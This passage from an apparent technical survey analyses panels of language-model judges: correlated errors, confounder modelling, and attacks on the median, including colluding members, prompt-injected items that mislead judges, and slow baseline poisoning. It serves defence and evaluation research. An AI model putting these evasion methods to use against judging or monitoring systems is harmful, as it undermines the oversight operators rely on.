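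A second measurement in the same paper is closer to the input the formula requires. It records whether each judge's scores fall within a set distance of the reference. The correlations between judges on this measure are 0.45 to 0.53, which would make three judges worth about one and a half independent ones. These correlations also enter a version of the geometric median's error bound for dependent judges. The bound stays the same, but the guaranteed probability that it holds becomes 1 − 1/(β² × effective size), where β must be below one half. That probability is above zero only if the effective size exceeds 4. At a correlation of 0.45, the effective size cannot exceed 2.2 however many judges are added, so no panel would get any guarantee.

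Even correlations between errors can mislead if some reference labels are wrong, because every judge that answered correctly then appears to err on the same item. Suppose judges choose between two answers and independently err 5% of the time, and 4% of the labels are wrong. Their apparent errors then have a correlation of 0.40, although their real errors are uncorrelated. The problem is worst for very accurate judges, because wrong labels cause a larger share of their apparent errors.

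### Nine judges and about two votes

Kohli tested nine judges against unusually careful labels. He took 1,000 items from each of three parts of ChaosNLI, a collection in which 100 people labelled every item, and counted the most common human label as correct. In two of the parts, MNLI and SNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, it is to choose the better of two explanations. Each sample contained equal shares of items with low, medium and high human disagreement. The judges, which included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, came from seven model families.

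To estimate how well independent judges would perform, Kohli measured how often each judge confused one label with another at each of the three levels of disagreement. Kohli then simulated each judge's vote separately at those rates and took the majority.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Effective panel size | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
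| Panel accuracy | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy if judges were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |

The panel fell 8 to 22 percentage points short of what it would have achieved if the judges' errors were independent. On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected with independent errors. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

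Ambiguous items explain some of the shared errors, since the most common human label may be wrong where people disagree. But on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective size was still only 2.67. Panels of ten simulated people, with labels drawn at random from the human answers to each item, had effective sizes of 4.0 to 5.8.

More sophisticated ways of combining the judges' outputs helped little. Kohli tried weighting judges by accuracy and using the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates from how the judges agree, without labels. These closed at most 11% of the gap to the independent case. A third method, which used the correlations to set the weights, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two answers, but did worse than a plain majority on AlphaNLI. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised their error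 correlation on MNLI from 0.39 to 0.46.

Kohli concludes that no weighting can extract a third independent vote from such a panel. The formula doesn't establish this, because it assumes equal weights. For example, if two of three judges always make identical errors and the third is independent, the effective size is 1.8 with equal weights, but it rises to 2 if the two identical judges get half a vote each. The experiments are better evidence for the conclusion than the formula, but they covered only a few methods. The comparison with the best single judge also slightly favors that judge, because identifying it requires the labels.

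### Stronger judges and mixed panels

More capable judges are not necessarily more independent. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 answer pairs from RewardBench 2. Each was right on 91–93% of pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.41 independent judges. Wrong labels in the benchmark could explain part of this correlation. Kohli avoided RewardBench 2 because language models had supplied some of its labels.

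Adding weaker judges can raise a panel's effective size without clearly improving its accuracy. When Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier models with five small open-weight ones, the effective size rose from 1.88 to 3.83. The eleven judges together reached 91.5% accuracy, compared with 93.3% for the three strongest alone. On 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of comparisons that includes safety, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0% for the three. These differences amount to seven and ten pairs, so neither is strong evidence of which panel is better.

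The jump in effective size partly reflects the weaker judges' extra errors. A judge that errs on 8% of items and one that errs on 34% cannot have an error correlation above about 0.41, even if the weaker judge repeats every mistake of the stronger one. Adding two coin flips to three judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.56 raises the effective size from 1.4 to 3.0, although the coins carry no information about the items. An operator should therefore not choose members by effective panel size alone.

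### Modelling the shared causes

In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) try to estimate what the members' errors have in common, instead of looking for independent members. They use the term "confounder" for a shared influence other than quality, such as a preference for long answers. If one judge's score is the true quality plus a length bonus b, and another's is the quality plus 2b, their mean contains a bonus of 1.5b. Doubling the first score and subtracting the second removes the bonus, which no average or median of the two can do.

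CARE has to discover such patterns without knowing the true quality. The version for numerical scores works in four steps:

1. Calculate how each pair of judges' scores vary together across many items, after allowing for the other judges' scores.
2. Split these relationships into direct links between particular judges and a few hidden factors that affect many judges.
3. Take the strongest hidden factor to be quality and the others to be confounders.
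4. Estimate each item's quality from its scores, using the judges' relationship to the quality factor.

The second step requires direct links to be few, and the theory also assumes that the hidden factors affect the judges in clearly distinct patterns. The third step is the most questionable, because CARE will mistake length for quality if the judges respond more consistently to length. A small set of human-rated items can guard against this. The version for yes-or-no verdicts and preferences also needs three groups of judges whose scores are independent once quality and the confounder are known.

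An earlier version from 2025, *From Many Voices to One*, reported that CARE reduced aggregation error by up to 25.15%, and the 2026 version reports up to 26.8%. The 26.8% reduction is relative to majority voting on UltraFeedback, where the reduction relative to the mean was only 9%. Zhao and colleagues tested 11 to 20 models with at most 14 billion parameters on 12 datasets. CARE had a lower error than the mean on all six datasets with numerical scores. The paper gives the average reduction as 17.37%, but its published errors work out to about 15%. It does not compare CARE with a median on these datasets.

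CARE's version for verdicts and preferences beat majority voting on all six sets of such data, by 3 to 21 percentage points. Its numerical version lost to majority voting on three of them. In another test, adding emojis or other decoration to answers changed the mean score by 0.51 points on a scale from 1 to 10 and CARE's score by 0.38. CARE therefore reduced the shared bias but did not remove it.

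Methods like CARE can't correct for some mistakes because they don't show up in the scores. If slang makes every judge score a harmful item exactly like a harmless one, no model of the scores can tell the two apart. This is a more serious objection than Kohli's, which is that these methods face the same limit as other aggregation because judges from the same family are hardly more correlated than judges from different ones. CARE's hidden factors can affect judges from any family, so Kohli's objection is weak.

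### Choosing members or modelling their errors

Using models from different companies is the simplest way to diversify a panel, but the evidence that it helps is mixed. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, supports the approach. It found an error correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. Its 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, and adding a model family helped more than adding a prompt. The panel also beat every individual judge, which Kohli's panel did not.

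In Kohli's study, judges from the same family were only slightly more correlated than judges from different families (about 0.44 versus 0.39), and the three most correlated pairs each contained judges from two different companies. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective size from 2.18 to 1.93. Hossain and colleagues found a clear benefit from mixing families on UltraFeedback but none on RewardBench 2.

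A better test of a new member is whether it is right on items that the rest of the panel gets wrong. This requires labelled items. Kohli's estimates of effective size settled after about 200 items, but an operator comparing panels with 5% error rates would see only about ten wrong decisions per panel in a sample that small. Candidates with different sources of information, such as human reviewers or a program that checks facts against a database, seem more promising than another language model that reads the same text.

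For a panel of three or five strong judges, choosing members this way is probably more useful than modelling, because with so few scores CARE has little data for separating quality from confounders. For a dozen or more small judges that give numerical scores, modelling looks better, since it improved on simple aggregation and needed no labelled data.

Modelling loses some of the median's protection. When scores are normally distributed, CARE's estimate is a weighted sum, so a member that suddenly gets stuck at 10 shifts it in proportion to that member's weight, as it would shift a mean. An operator who expects both shared bias and broken members could use the model to correct each member's score for the confounders and then take the median of the corrected scores, but Zhao and colleagues did not test this combination.

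## Adversaries who aim at the median

Ordinary faults sometimes produce a wrong majority, but an adversary can cause one deliberately. An adversary who controls some members chooses their scores, and one who controls none may still be able to write the item being scored.

### Collusion within the honest range

An adversary gains nothing from extreme scores, because the median depends only on how many scores lie on each side of it. In the second section, an adversary who controlled two of five panel members got a harmless item rejected by returning two 10s. The honest scores were 2, 3 and 6, so the median was 6. Two 6s would have given the same median, and two 5s would still have got the item rejected, since the panel rejects at 5. Both corrupted scores have to err in the same direction, because opposite errors cancel out.

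Corrupted scores inside the honest range also get past outlier filters, which discard scores far from the rest. With scores of 2, 3, 6, 6 and 6, a filter that drops the score furthest from the median removes the honest 2. Test items with known answers catch the colluding members only if they cheat on those items too.

### The gap near the middle

The rank bound implies that corrupting one score moves the median no further than the next score, but that score can be far away. With scores of 1, 2, 3, 8 and 9, changing the 1 to 10 moves the median from 3 to 8, while the mean moves only from 4.6 to 6.4.

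The corrupted member can set the median to any value between 3 and 8 by returning that value, so it doesn't need to go as high as 10. A filter that measures each score's distance from the median would compute a distance of zero for the corrupted score.

If the fourth score were 4 instead of 8, the same change would move the median only from 3 to 4. The median is therefore most vulnerable on items that split the panel into two camps, for example when some members detect a violation and others do not. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa justify the median with a safe case, in which four jurors give about 0.1 and the fifth gives 0.6, so no single juror could move the median far. An adversary who can choose when to cheat will wait for a contentious item, and may recognise one without seeing the other scores.

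### An attack on model training

Machine-learning researchers met this kind of collusion in distributed training. A server sends a model to many computers, called workers, each worker trains it on different data, and the server combines the parameters they return. To guard against faulty workers, some servers average only the values closest to each parameter's median. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that harmful values can lie close to honest ones, contrary to what the designers of such defences had assumed.

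In one example, an attacker controls 24 of 50 workers and needs two honest workers on the same side to make a majority of 26. All 24 therefore report a value 1.75 standard deviations above the honest mean, low enough that a few honest workers may report higher values. This is close to the worst they could do with any values, since the maximum-bias formula from the second section gives 1.77σ for a corrupted share of 48%.

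Baruch and colleagues state that enough honest workers will lie above the chosen value with high probability. With 26 honest workers and normal noise, the probability is only about 28%. The attack remains almost as effective when too few do, because the median then lands on or next to the highest honest values below the chosen value and is still typically more than one standard deviation too high.

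The attacker doesn't need to see the honest workers' data, because it can estimate the mean and spread well enough from the corrupted workers' data. With 20% of the workers corrupted, the attack cut the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 image classifier by 50%.

An adversary can use the same approach in a single round of judging. The corrupted judges can first score the item normally to estimate the range of honest scores, then submit scores near the edge of that range. This does less damage than in training, where each round starts from the result of the last and small shifts in many parameters accumulate, because a panel scores each item afresh. For a large panel with 20% of its members corrupted, the maximum bias is 0.32σ, as calculated in the second section, which matters only for items near the threshold. The next section covers the separate problem of slow manipulation over many rounds.

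### Members with a stake in the result

Some panel members have owners who care about the result but aren't trying to sabotage the panel. For example, a vendor whose model serves as a judge may want a particular score for its own chatbot. Economists call a rule strategyproof if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting what they want.

Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 that the median is strategyproof when preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each voter has a favourite result and likes other results less the further they lie from it in either direction (recounted in El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, 2021). Suppose a vendor's favourite is 3 and the median is 5. Reporting any other score below 5 leaves the median at 5, and reporting a score above 5 can only raise it, further from 3. Under a mean, the vendor can gain by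 exaggerating. If the scores are 3, 5, 5, 6 and 6, the mean is 5, and the vendor can lower it to 4.4 by reporting 0 instead of 3.

The theorem also applies to groups, so no coalition can bring the median closer to every member's favourite by misreporting. Voters who are all below the median cannot lower it, and a coalition with voters on both sides cannot move it without making a member worse off.

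The theorem gives no protection against the colluding members described earlier, because it defines honesty as reporting the result one wants. If an adversary wants a score of 10 and its two members return 10, their reports are honest by this definition. The theorem guarantees only that no other report would serve the adversary better, not that 10 is a fair assessment of the item.

The theorem also doesn't cover a coalition that pays voters who lose from the change, since those voters then care about the payment as well as the result. Preferences can also have more than one peak. Suppose a vendor most wants a 3 and least wants a 5, because the operator sends results between 4 and 6 to a human reviewer. If the other four scores are 4, 5, 7 and 8, the vendor's honest score of 3 gives a median of 5, but a false score of 7 raises the median to 7 and avoids the review.

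El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that an even panel that averages its two middle scores is not strategyproof. If two voters want 4 and 6, the first can move the midpoint from 5 to 4 by reporting 2. Moulin fixed this by adding a fictitious voter. For example, adding a fixed score of 0 to a panel of four makes the median the lower of the two real middle scores, which is one of the fixes in the first section.

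### Misreporting with several attributes

With several attributes, a voter acting alone still cannot gain under the coordinate-wise median, but a coalition can. Suppose three voters want (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). If they report these preferences, the result is (0, 0, 0), at a distance of 1 from each favourite. If all three report (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) instead, the result is that vector, which is only 0.82 from each favourite.

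The geometric median can reward even a single voter for misreporting, as *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (2020) notes. Suppose two judges report (0, 0) and (10, 0), and the owner of a third wants the aggregate to be (0, 4). If the third judge reports (0, 4), the geometric median is (1.06, 1.33), which is 2.87 from the owner's target. If it reports (0, 6.74), the geometric median is (1.61, 1.79), which is only 2.74 away. The exaggeration works because it changes the direction in which the third report pulls the median.

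The gain here is about 5%, but El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that, for any factor, some arrangement of votes lets one voter bring the result that many times closer to its favourite by misreporting. The extreme cases require the other vectors to lie almost on a line and the voter's favourite to be in a very particular place, so El-Mhamdi and colleagues expect strong incentives to misreport to be rare. They also warn of a vicious circle, because the best false report lies closer to that line, which increases the next voter's incentive to misreport.

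The paper does prove a limit on how much a voter can gain when there are many voters and their vectors come independently from a smooth distribution over at least five attributes. The limit depends on how sharply the average distance to the votes rises with distance from the geometric median. If it rises equally sharply in all directions, a voter can gain almost nothing. If its curvature is four times as great in one direction as in another, the limit on the gain is at least 25% and may be as high as 300%. The result does not apply to a panel of five judges with correlated errors, because the panel is small and its votes are not independent. This is another reason, besides those in the third section, to prefer the coordinate-wise median for small panels.

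### Items crafted to mislead the panel

An adversary who controls no panel members can still write an item that misleads a majority of them. On a panel of five, the adversary has to mislead three and can aim at the three weakest. If two would have been wrong anyway, misleading one more is enough.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, measured how well single judges resist such texts. Their test suite, RobustJudge, applies 15 kinds of attack to deliberately poor answers. In the main comparison, which used four judges and machine translations, the most effective attack combined several kinds of injected instruction. It succeeded in 94.55% of cases when judges scored one answer, and in 51.06% when they chose between the poor answer and a good one.

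The first figure counts any rise in the score, after adjusting for changes in the answer's quality, so it greatly overstates how many decisions change. For GPT-5, for example, it averaged 82.82% over seven attacks, but the average rise was only about 12% of the scale. A rise of that size changes a member's vote only when the score was already near the threshold.

With one widely used prompt, a fake-completion attack made Llama-3.1-8B prefer the worse translation in 0% of comparisons, OpenChat-3.5 in 3.3%, Qwen2.5-7B in 39.2% and Mistral-7B in 96.3%. Li and colleagues did not combine these judges, but the rates limit how often a majority of three could have failed on the same comparisons. A majority vote of OpenChat, Qwen and Mistral would have failed on at least 35.4% of them, because Qwen and Mistral must both have failed on that many. It would have failed on at most 42.5%, because it fails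 only when OpenChat or Qwen does. Replacing Mistral with Llama would have lowered this maximum to 3.3%. When failure rates differ this much, a panel of three fails about as often as its second-weakest member.

Which members are most vulnerable to an attack depends on the prompt, so an operator cannot simply look them up. With a different prompt, the same attack succeeded against Llama in 73.3% of comparisons. A prompt that Li and colleagues optimised for resistance reduced the success rate against Mistral from 96.3% to 14.2%.

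To corrupt a majority, an attacker also needs the same text to work on several members. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an adaptive attack, which searches for a text that works on a given judge, succeeded in up to 73.8% of cases. Attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, both now old models, succeeded in 25.3% to 45.7% of cases. Attacks transferred from one open model to another at rates of 50.5% to 62.6%.

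Suppose a text misleads one member of a five-member panel and has a 50.5% chance of misleading each of the other four. If those chances are independent, the text has about a 69% chance of misleading a majority. If they are correlated in the way that most favours the panel, the chance is still 34%. Both figures hold only if each success changes a vote, which the published rates do not establish.

Tests on single judges cannot show how often the same text would fool several judges in a real panel. The experiments by Acharya and colleagues do not show this either, because they replaced judges' scores at random, whereas a crafted text acts on every judge at once. A direct test would optimise texts against the whole panel and count the changed decisions.

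The published rates may also understate what a determined adversary can do, since Li and colleagues did not test attackers who know which defences are in place. In their case study of two commercial judging services from Alibaba Cloud, standard attacks had little effect on the one flawed answer they examined, but an attack that combined padding with text refined against the returned scores raised the answer's score to about 8 out of 10. An operator can make such refinement harder by returning only the panel's decision, not the members' scores.

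Screening texts before they reach the panel causes false rejections. In RobustJudge, the defence with the best overall balance was a language model that looks for manipulation. It reduced the attack success rate from about 60% to 27% but also blocked a third of ordinary answers.

### Limiting each member's influence

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, object that the median sets no limit on what one voter can do, as the gap example shows. Their regularised median adds a pull towards a default score, here zero. It is the value z that minimises

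z²/(2L) + Σ|z − sᵢ|

where the sᵢ are the members' scores and L is a limit that the operator chooses. Each score pulls on z with a force of one, and the new term pulls z back towards zero with a force of z/L. Unless z coincides with a score, it settles at L times the number of scores above it minus the number below it. Adding or removing one member therefore moves the result by at most L. Changing a score has the same effect as removing one member and adding another, so it can move the result by up to 2L.

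With L = 2, the scores 1, 2, 3, 8 and 9 give a regularised median of 2. Changing the 1 to 10 raises the regularised median only to 3, but raises the ordinary median from 3 to 8.

When a fixed panel makes accept-or-reject decisions, this protection amounts to a k-of-n rule with a larger k than the ordinary median uses. The regularised median reaches a threshold t exactly when flags outnumber non-flags by at least t/L. With five members, t = 5 and L = 2, the margin must be at least 2.5, which takes four flags. With L = 1, it takes all five. The larger k makes it harder for colluding members to get a harmless item rejected but easier for them to get a harmful one accepted. With L = 2, two of them can block a rejection that would otherwise have been unanimous.

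The method is more useful when the number of scorers varies from item to item, the problem Allouah and colleagues set out to solve. On a platform with millions of posts, a malicious user may be the only one to rate a given post. If that user gives it a 10, the median is 10, but the regularised median with L = 2 is only 2. Honest users face the same limit, so it takes at least four of them to raise a post's score to 8.

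In simulations with 150 voters, Allouah and colleagues tested a larger algorithm that also converts the voters' scores to a common scale. A strict limit of L = 0.1 reduced its accuracy only slightly when all voters were honest and increased it when some were malicious.

### Drawing members at random

An operator can also keep the adversary from knowing which members will judge an item. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) analyses the simplest version, in which the system picks one classifier at random after the adversary has altered the item. The paper defines a member's adversarial risk as the share of items that some permitted alteration makes that member misclassify.

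If the members' risks in increasing order are η₁, η₂, …, η_M, the risk of the random draw is at least the smallest of η₁, η₂/2, …, η_M/M, and at most η_M. For five members with a risk of 60% each, it is therefore between 12% and 60%. It can be as low as 12% only if no alteration misleads two members at once. The upper limit is an advantage over a majority vote, which can have a higher risk than any of its members, as the previous section showed.

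For two members, Dbouk and Shanbhag give an exact condition for when picking one at random, with equal probability, has a lower risk than always using the better one. The share of items on which the adversary can mislead each member separately, but not both with the same alteration, must exceed the difference between the two risks. If the risks are 40% and 50%, a share of 20% gives the random pick a risk of 35%. With a share of 5%, the better member alone has the lower risk. A large share is hard to achieve in practice because alterations that mislead one classifier often mislead others.

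The measured gains are modest. Drawing one at random from four or five image classifiers trained for the purpose was 2.8 to 5.4 percentage points more accurate under attack than using a single classifier. Earlier work by others had reported gains of about 15 points, but *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag) had shown that a better-designed attack made the random draw less accurate than a single classifier.

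Using one randomly drawn judge instead of the whole panel saves most of the compute but gives up the majority vote. A text that misleads two of five judges fails against the median but succeeds 40% of the time against a random judge. An adversary who can submit it five times has a 92% chance of getting it through at least once. The error rate on ordinary items also returns to that of a single judge.

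Drawing a panel at random from a larger pool and taking the median keeps some of both kinds of protection, although Dbouk and Shanbhag's theorems do not cover this arrangement. Suppose a text misleads exactly three of 15 judges. If those three sit on a fixed panel of five, the text always succeeds, but against five judges drawn at random it succeeds only 2.2% of the time. However, the operator has to maintain 15 good enough judges, and the same item may pass with one draw and fail with another. The random draw also helps much less against a text that misleads most of the pool. If a text misleads nine of the 15 judges, a random panel of five is wrong 71% of the time.

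## Gradual distribution shift

Members' errors can also grow over months without any adversary. Sometimes the items change, for example when users adopt slang that the members never saw in training. This is distribution shift in the strict sense, and it affects even members that stay the same. The members can also change when a vendor replaces the model behind a service. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of language models as peer reviewers, counts five versions of Anthropic's Opus between February and September 2026. In both cases, scores drift from where they were when the operator set the threshold.

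### Drift that all members share

The median is translation equivariant, as the second section explained, so a drift that all members share shifts the median by the same amount. If every member becomes one point harsher, the panel does too, whatever its size. If the panel rejects items with a median of 5 or more, it now also rejects every item whose median used to be at least 4 but below 5. The members still agree with one another as much as before, so measuring their agreement won't reveal the drift.

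The mean has the same problem, and so does any rule that uses only the current scores. If the scores are one point higher than last year, such a rule cannot distinguish members that have become harsher from an item that is more harmful.

### Drift at different speeds

Suppose all five members initially score a certain kind of harmless item at 2, and the panel rejects at 5. Some members' scores then drift upward by 0.6 points a month, while the others stay at 2.

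| Drifting members | Mean reaches 5 after | Median reaches 5 after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | never | never |
| 2 | 12.5 months | never |
| 3 | 8.3 months | 5 months |
| 4 | 6.25 months | 5 months |
| 5 | 5 months | 5 months |

With two drifting members, the mean rises by 2 × 0.6 / 5 = 0.24 points a month and takes 12.5 months to rise by 3. With one, the mean cannot exceed 3.6, because the drifting member's score stops at 10. The median stays at 2 in both cases, but once three members drift, it rises as fast as they do. It is then worse than the mean, because it rises by 3 points 3.3 months sooner and leaves an operator that much less time to notice the problem.

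The median can also hide how close the panel is to failure. After five months with two drifting members, the median is still 2, but the vote is 3–2. The panel could originally tolerate two corrupted members on such an item and can now tolerate no more. An operator who records only the median would see no change, so the votes are worth recording too.

If every member drifts at its own speed from the same starting score, the median equals the score of the member with the middle speed. With speeds of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1 point a month, the median rises by 0.3 a month and the mean by 0.4.

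The median's protection against a drifting minority also requires the other members to agree. The harmless item from the first section had scores of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 6. If the 1 and one of the 2s rise by 0.6 a month, the median rejects the item after 6.7 months, because the 6 already counts as a flag. The mean would reject it after 9.2 months.

### When a vendor replaces a judge

Studies that track a whole panel over months of use are hard to find. The closest ones compare successive versions of individual judges on the same texts.

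In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 judges grade 977 Portuguese school essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The judges included five pairs of older and newer models. In every pair, the newer model was harsher or more lenient than the older one by more than chance could explain, and the largest shift was 133 points. If one judge on a panel of five shifted that much, the mean would move by about 27 points, while the median would move at most to the next score in the ranking.

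A newer judge can be harsher or more lenient than the one it replaces. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested replacements on machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations, and DeepSeek's pro model was more lenient than its flash model by 0.42. GPT-5.5 was harsher than GPT-5.4 by 0.45. Gemma 4 also seemed harsher than Gemma 3, but the difference was too uncertain to establish. Some of these shifts may therefore cancel out in a panel with members from several vendors, although the study tested too few replacements to rule out a common tendency. Having several members from one vendor is riskier because a single release may replace them all.

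A replacement model may not shift all scores by the same amount. Compared with Gemma 3, Gemma 4 was harsher by 0.80 standard deviations on the weakest third of the proposals and more lenient by 0.43 on the strongest third. Subtracting the average shift would correct neither group. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave the same score to 93% of the proposals, though it wrote a different justification for each. On a panel, such a member almost always votes the same way. If its usual score is below the threshold, a panel of five can reject a proposal that gets that score only if three of the other four members flag it.

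A newer judge is also not necessarily better. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared successive sizes of Qwen3 and successive releases of MiniMax on four datasets. The only reliable improvement between neighbouring models was from the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 to the 4-billion-parameter one. Asking one judge several times does not correct drift, because every answer contains the same shift. Sunkavalli found that repetition made scores more stable, but on most of the essay sets they were still less accurate than a second trained human's.

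### Medians over past scores

An operator can cope with shared drift by judging items relative to recent ones. For example, the operator could use the median of the panel's scores for the last w items as a baseline and reject any item that scores at least 3 points above it. If all scores rise slowly by the same amount, the baseline rises with them and the panel's decisions hardly change.

The baseline reacts late to a sudden change. Suppose the window holds 101 items, the scores have no noise, and an update raises every new score by one point. The first 50 items after the update leave the baseline unchanged, because old scores are still a majority of the window. The 51st raises it by the full point. The mean of the same window would start to rise at once, by about 0.01 per item, and would finish after 101 items. The benefit of the delay is that a burst of up to 50 unusual items cannot move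 the median beyond the range of the ordinary scores in the window.

When scores rise or fall steadily, the baseline always lags behind them. If they rise by r per item, the middle score in a window of w items is (w−1)/2 items old, so the baseline is too low by r(w−1)/2. The mean has the same lag. If scores rise by 0.6 points a month and the window covers three months, the baseline is about 1.5 months old and 0.9 points too low. This makes the panel 0.9 points too strict, but the error stops growing once the window has filled.

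A shorter window reduces the lag but makes the baseline noisier. If scores vary normally around the trend with standard deviation σ, the baseline's standard deviation is about 1.25σ/√w. Adding the squares of the lag and the noise and minimising the total gives

w ≈ (πσ²/r²)^(1/3)

With 1,000 items a month, σ = 2 and a drift of 0.6 points a month, the best window is about 330 items, or ten days. If the drift is ten times slower, the best window is about 1,500 items. Bursts of similar items may require a longer window than this formula gives. A burst of 200 similar posts would be a majority of a 330-item window, and the window would have to exceed 400 items to keep them in the minority.

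A moving baseline can also hide real change. If items become one point more harmful, the baseline rises by one point and the panel accepts items that it should reject. The panel then applies a standard relative to recent traffic, and safety rules are rarely meant to work that way.

### Moving the baseline in small steps

An adversary can exploit this by sending items that raise the baseline. A windowed median limits the rise as long as the adversary supplies fewer than half of the items in the window, because the rank bound applies to items in a window as it does to members of a panel. But many systems first discard scores that are far from the current baseline, and this filter can remove the protection.

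Suppose the ordinary items each week score 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4, with a median of 2. An adversary adds four items a week. If nothing filters the scores, the baseline never rises above 3, even if all four items score 10.

Now suppose the operator discards scores more than one point from the previous week's baseline. The adversary sends items that score exactly one point above it:

| Week | Accepted range | Accepted ordinary scores | Adversary's scores | New baseline |
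|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 3 | 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 | four at 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 to 4 | 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 | four at 4 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 2.5 to 4.5 | 3, 3, 4 | four at 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 3.5 to 5.5 | 4 | four at 5.5 | 5.5 |

By the fifth week, the filter discards every ordinary score and accepts only the adversary's. The rejection threshold, which is set 3 points above the baseline, has risen from 5 to 8.5 in four weeks. The change looks like ordinary drift to an operator who checks only the accepted scores.

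*The Frog-Boiling Attack* (Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues) demonstrated this kind of manipulation on network coordinate systems. These systems give each computer a position in an imaginary space, where the distance between two computers predicts a message's round-trip time between them. Computers adjust their positions using the positions their neighbours report. Earlier researchers had added a filter that rejects reports too different from recent ones. The attackers shifted their reported positions towards a distant target by only about 2 milliseconds at a time. The filter accepted these reports and added them to the history it used to check later ones.

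The experiment ran on PlanetLab, a research network with an estimated 400 machines. The median prediction error was 12% without attackers. At 500 minutes, with attackers making up 11% of the machines, the error was 25%. Random false reports had caused an error of 23% in a system with no filter. At 1,000 minutes, attackers making up 5% of the machines pushed the error above 50%. Steps of 5 or 10 milliseconds began to cause damage after two hours instead of four, and the filter did not stop them either. The machines did not take medians, but the weakness was in the filter, which learned from whatever reports it accepted.

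*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studied a similar attack on a detector of unusual traffic in Abilene, an American research network. Every week, the detector learned what normal traffic looked like from the previous week's data, after removing anything it had flagged. The attacker planned to flood a victim with traffic along one route, and first sent extra traffic along it so that the later flood would look normal.

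Without this preparation, the detector missed 3.67% of the floods. When the attacker raised traffic on the affected links by an average of 10% during a single week, the detector missed 28%. An increase of about 18% during that week made it miss half. An attacker who increased traffic by 5% a week reached the same miss rate after three weeks. At weekly growth rates of 5% or less, the detector rejected about 5% of the added traffic.

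Rubinstein and colleagues used simulated traffic with no underlying trend for the tests that spanned several weeks, explaining that the real traffic changed too much for the detector to work consistently from one week to the next. Natural drift would have made the attack even harder to recognise. Their defence replaced the variance, which a few extreme values can inflate, with a measure of spread based on medians. They report that poisoning had little effect on this defence, though it still requires most of the data to be clean.

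Later research has tried to calculate how far such attacks can go. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* derives the best attack on a detector that measures distance from a moving centre, and bounds its effect for attackers with full or limited control. Attackers can also target drift detectors, which Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) study for malware in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*.

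### Comparing each member with the others

If only a minority of members drift, the operator can find them without labels. Shicht and Cassuto (2025), in *Detecting Erroneous Classifiers in Batch Distributed Inference*, describe three ways to do this for binary classifiers. They assume that exactly one member is faulty and that its output flips at random on some share of the items.

The simplest detector counts how often each member disagrees with the majority of the others over a batch of items, and flags the one with the most disagreements. The second uses how often each pair of members normally agrees, and flags the member whose agreement with the others has fallen most. Both always flag a member, even when every member is sound. The third also uses how often each member normally gives each label. It calculates how unlikely the batch would be if a given member were sound, and flags a member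 only if this measure exceeds a threshold.

Shicht and Cassuto tested the first detector on panels of four neural networks that distinguished even from odd handwritten digits. After each batch of 100 to 300 images, they removed the network the detector identified as faulty. When the faulty network flipped many labels, the remaining panel was almost as accurate as if they had always removed the right one. When it flipped very few labels, they often removed a sound network instead.

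Comparing scores can reveal drift before any vote changes. A member whose score drifts from 2 to 2.6 still votes to accept, but its average distance from the median of the other members' scores grows by 0.6. If that distance varies between items with a standard deviation of 2, its average over 100 items has a standard error of 0.2, so an operator could probably notice the drift after a month.

All such comparisons fail when most members drift together. Suppose four of five members now flag a batch of 100 harmless items and the fifth correctly accepts them. The fifth disagrees with the majority of the others on all 100 items. Each of the other four disagrees with its majority on none, because three of the four members it is compared with also flag them. The first detector therefore singles out the only correct member as faulty. If an operator removed that member, all four remaining members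 would wrongly flag the batch.

When three of the five members are drifting, the other four are tied 2–2 for each drifting member, so the first detector's result depends on how it breaks ties. If all pairs normally agree equally often, the second detector flags one of the two sound members, because each sound member has lost agreement with three others while each drifting member has lost it with only two.

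If all five members drift equally, the first two detectors register no new disagreement. The third might react, because every member flags more items than usual. But it would attribute the change to one member, and a real increase in harmful items would have the same effect.

### Reference items with known labels

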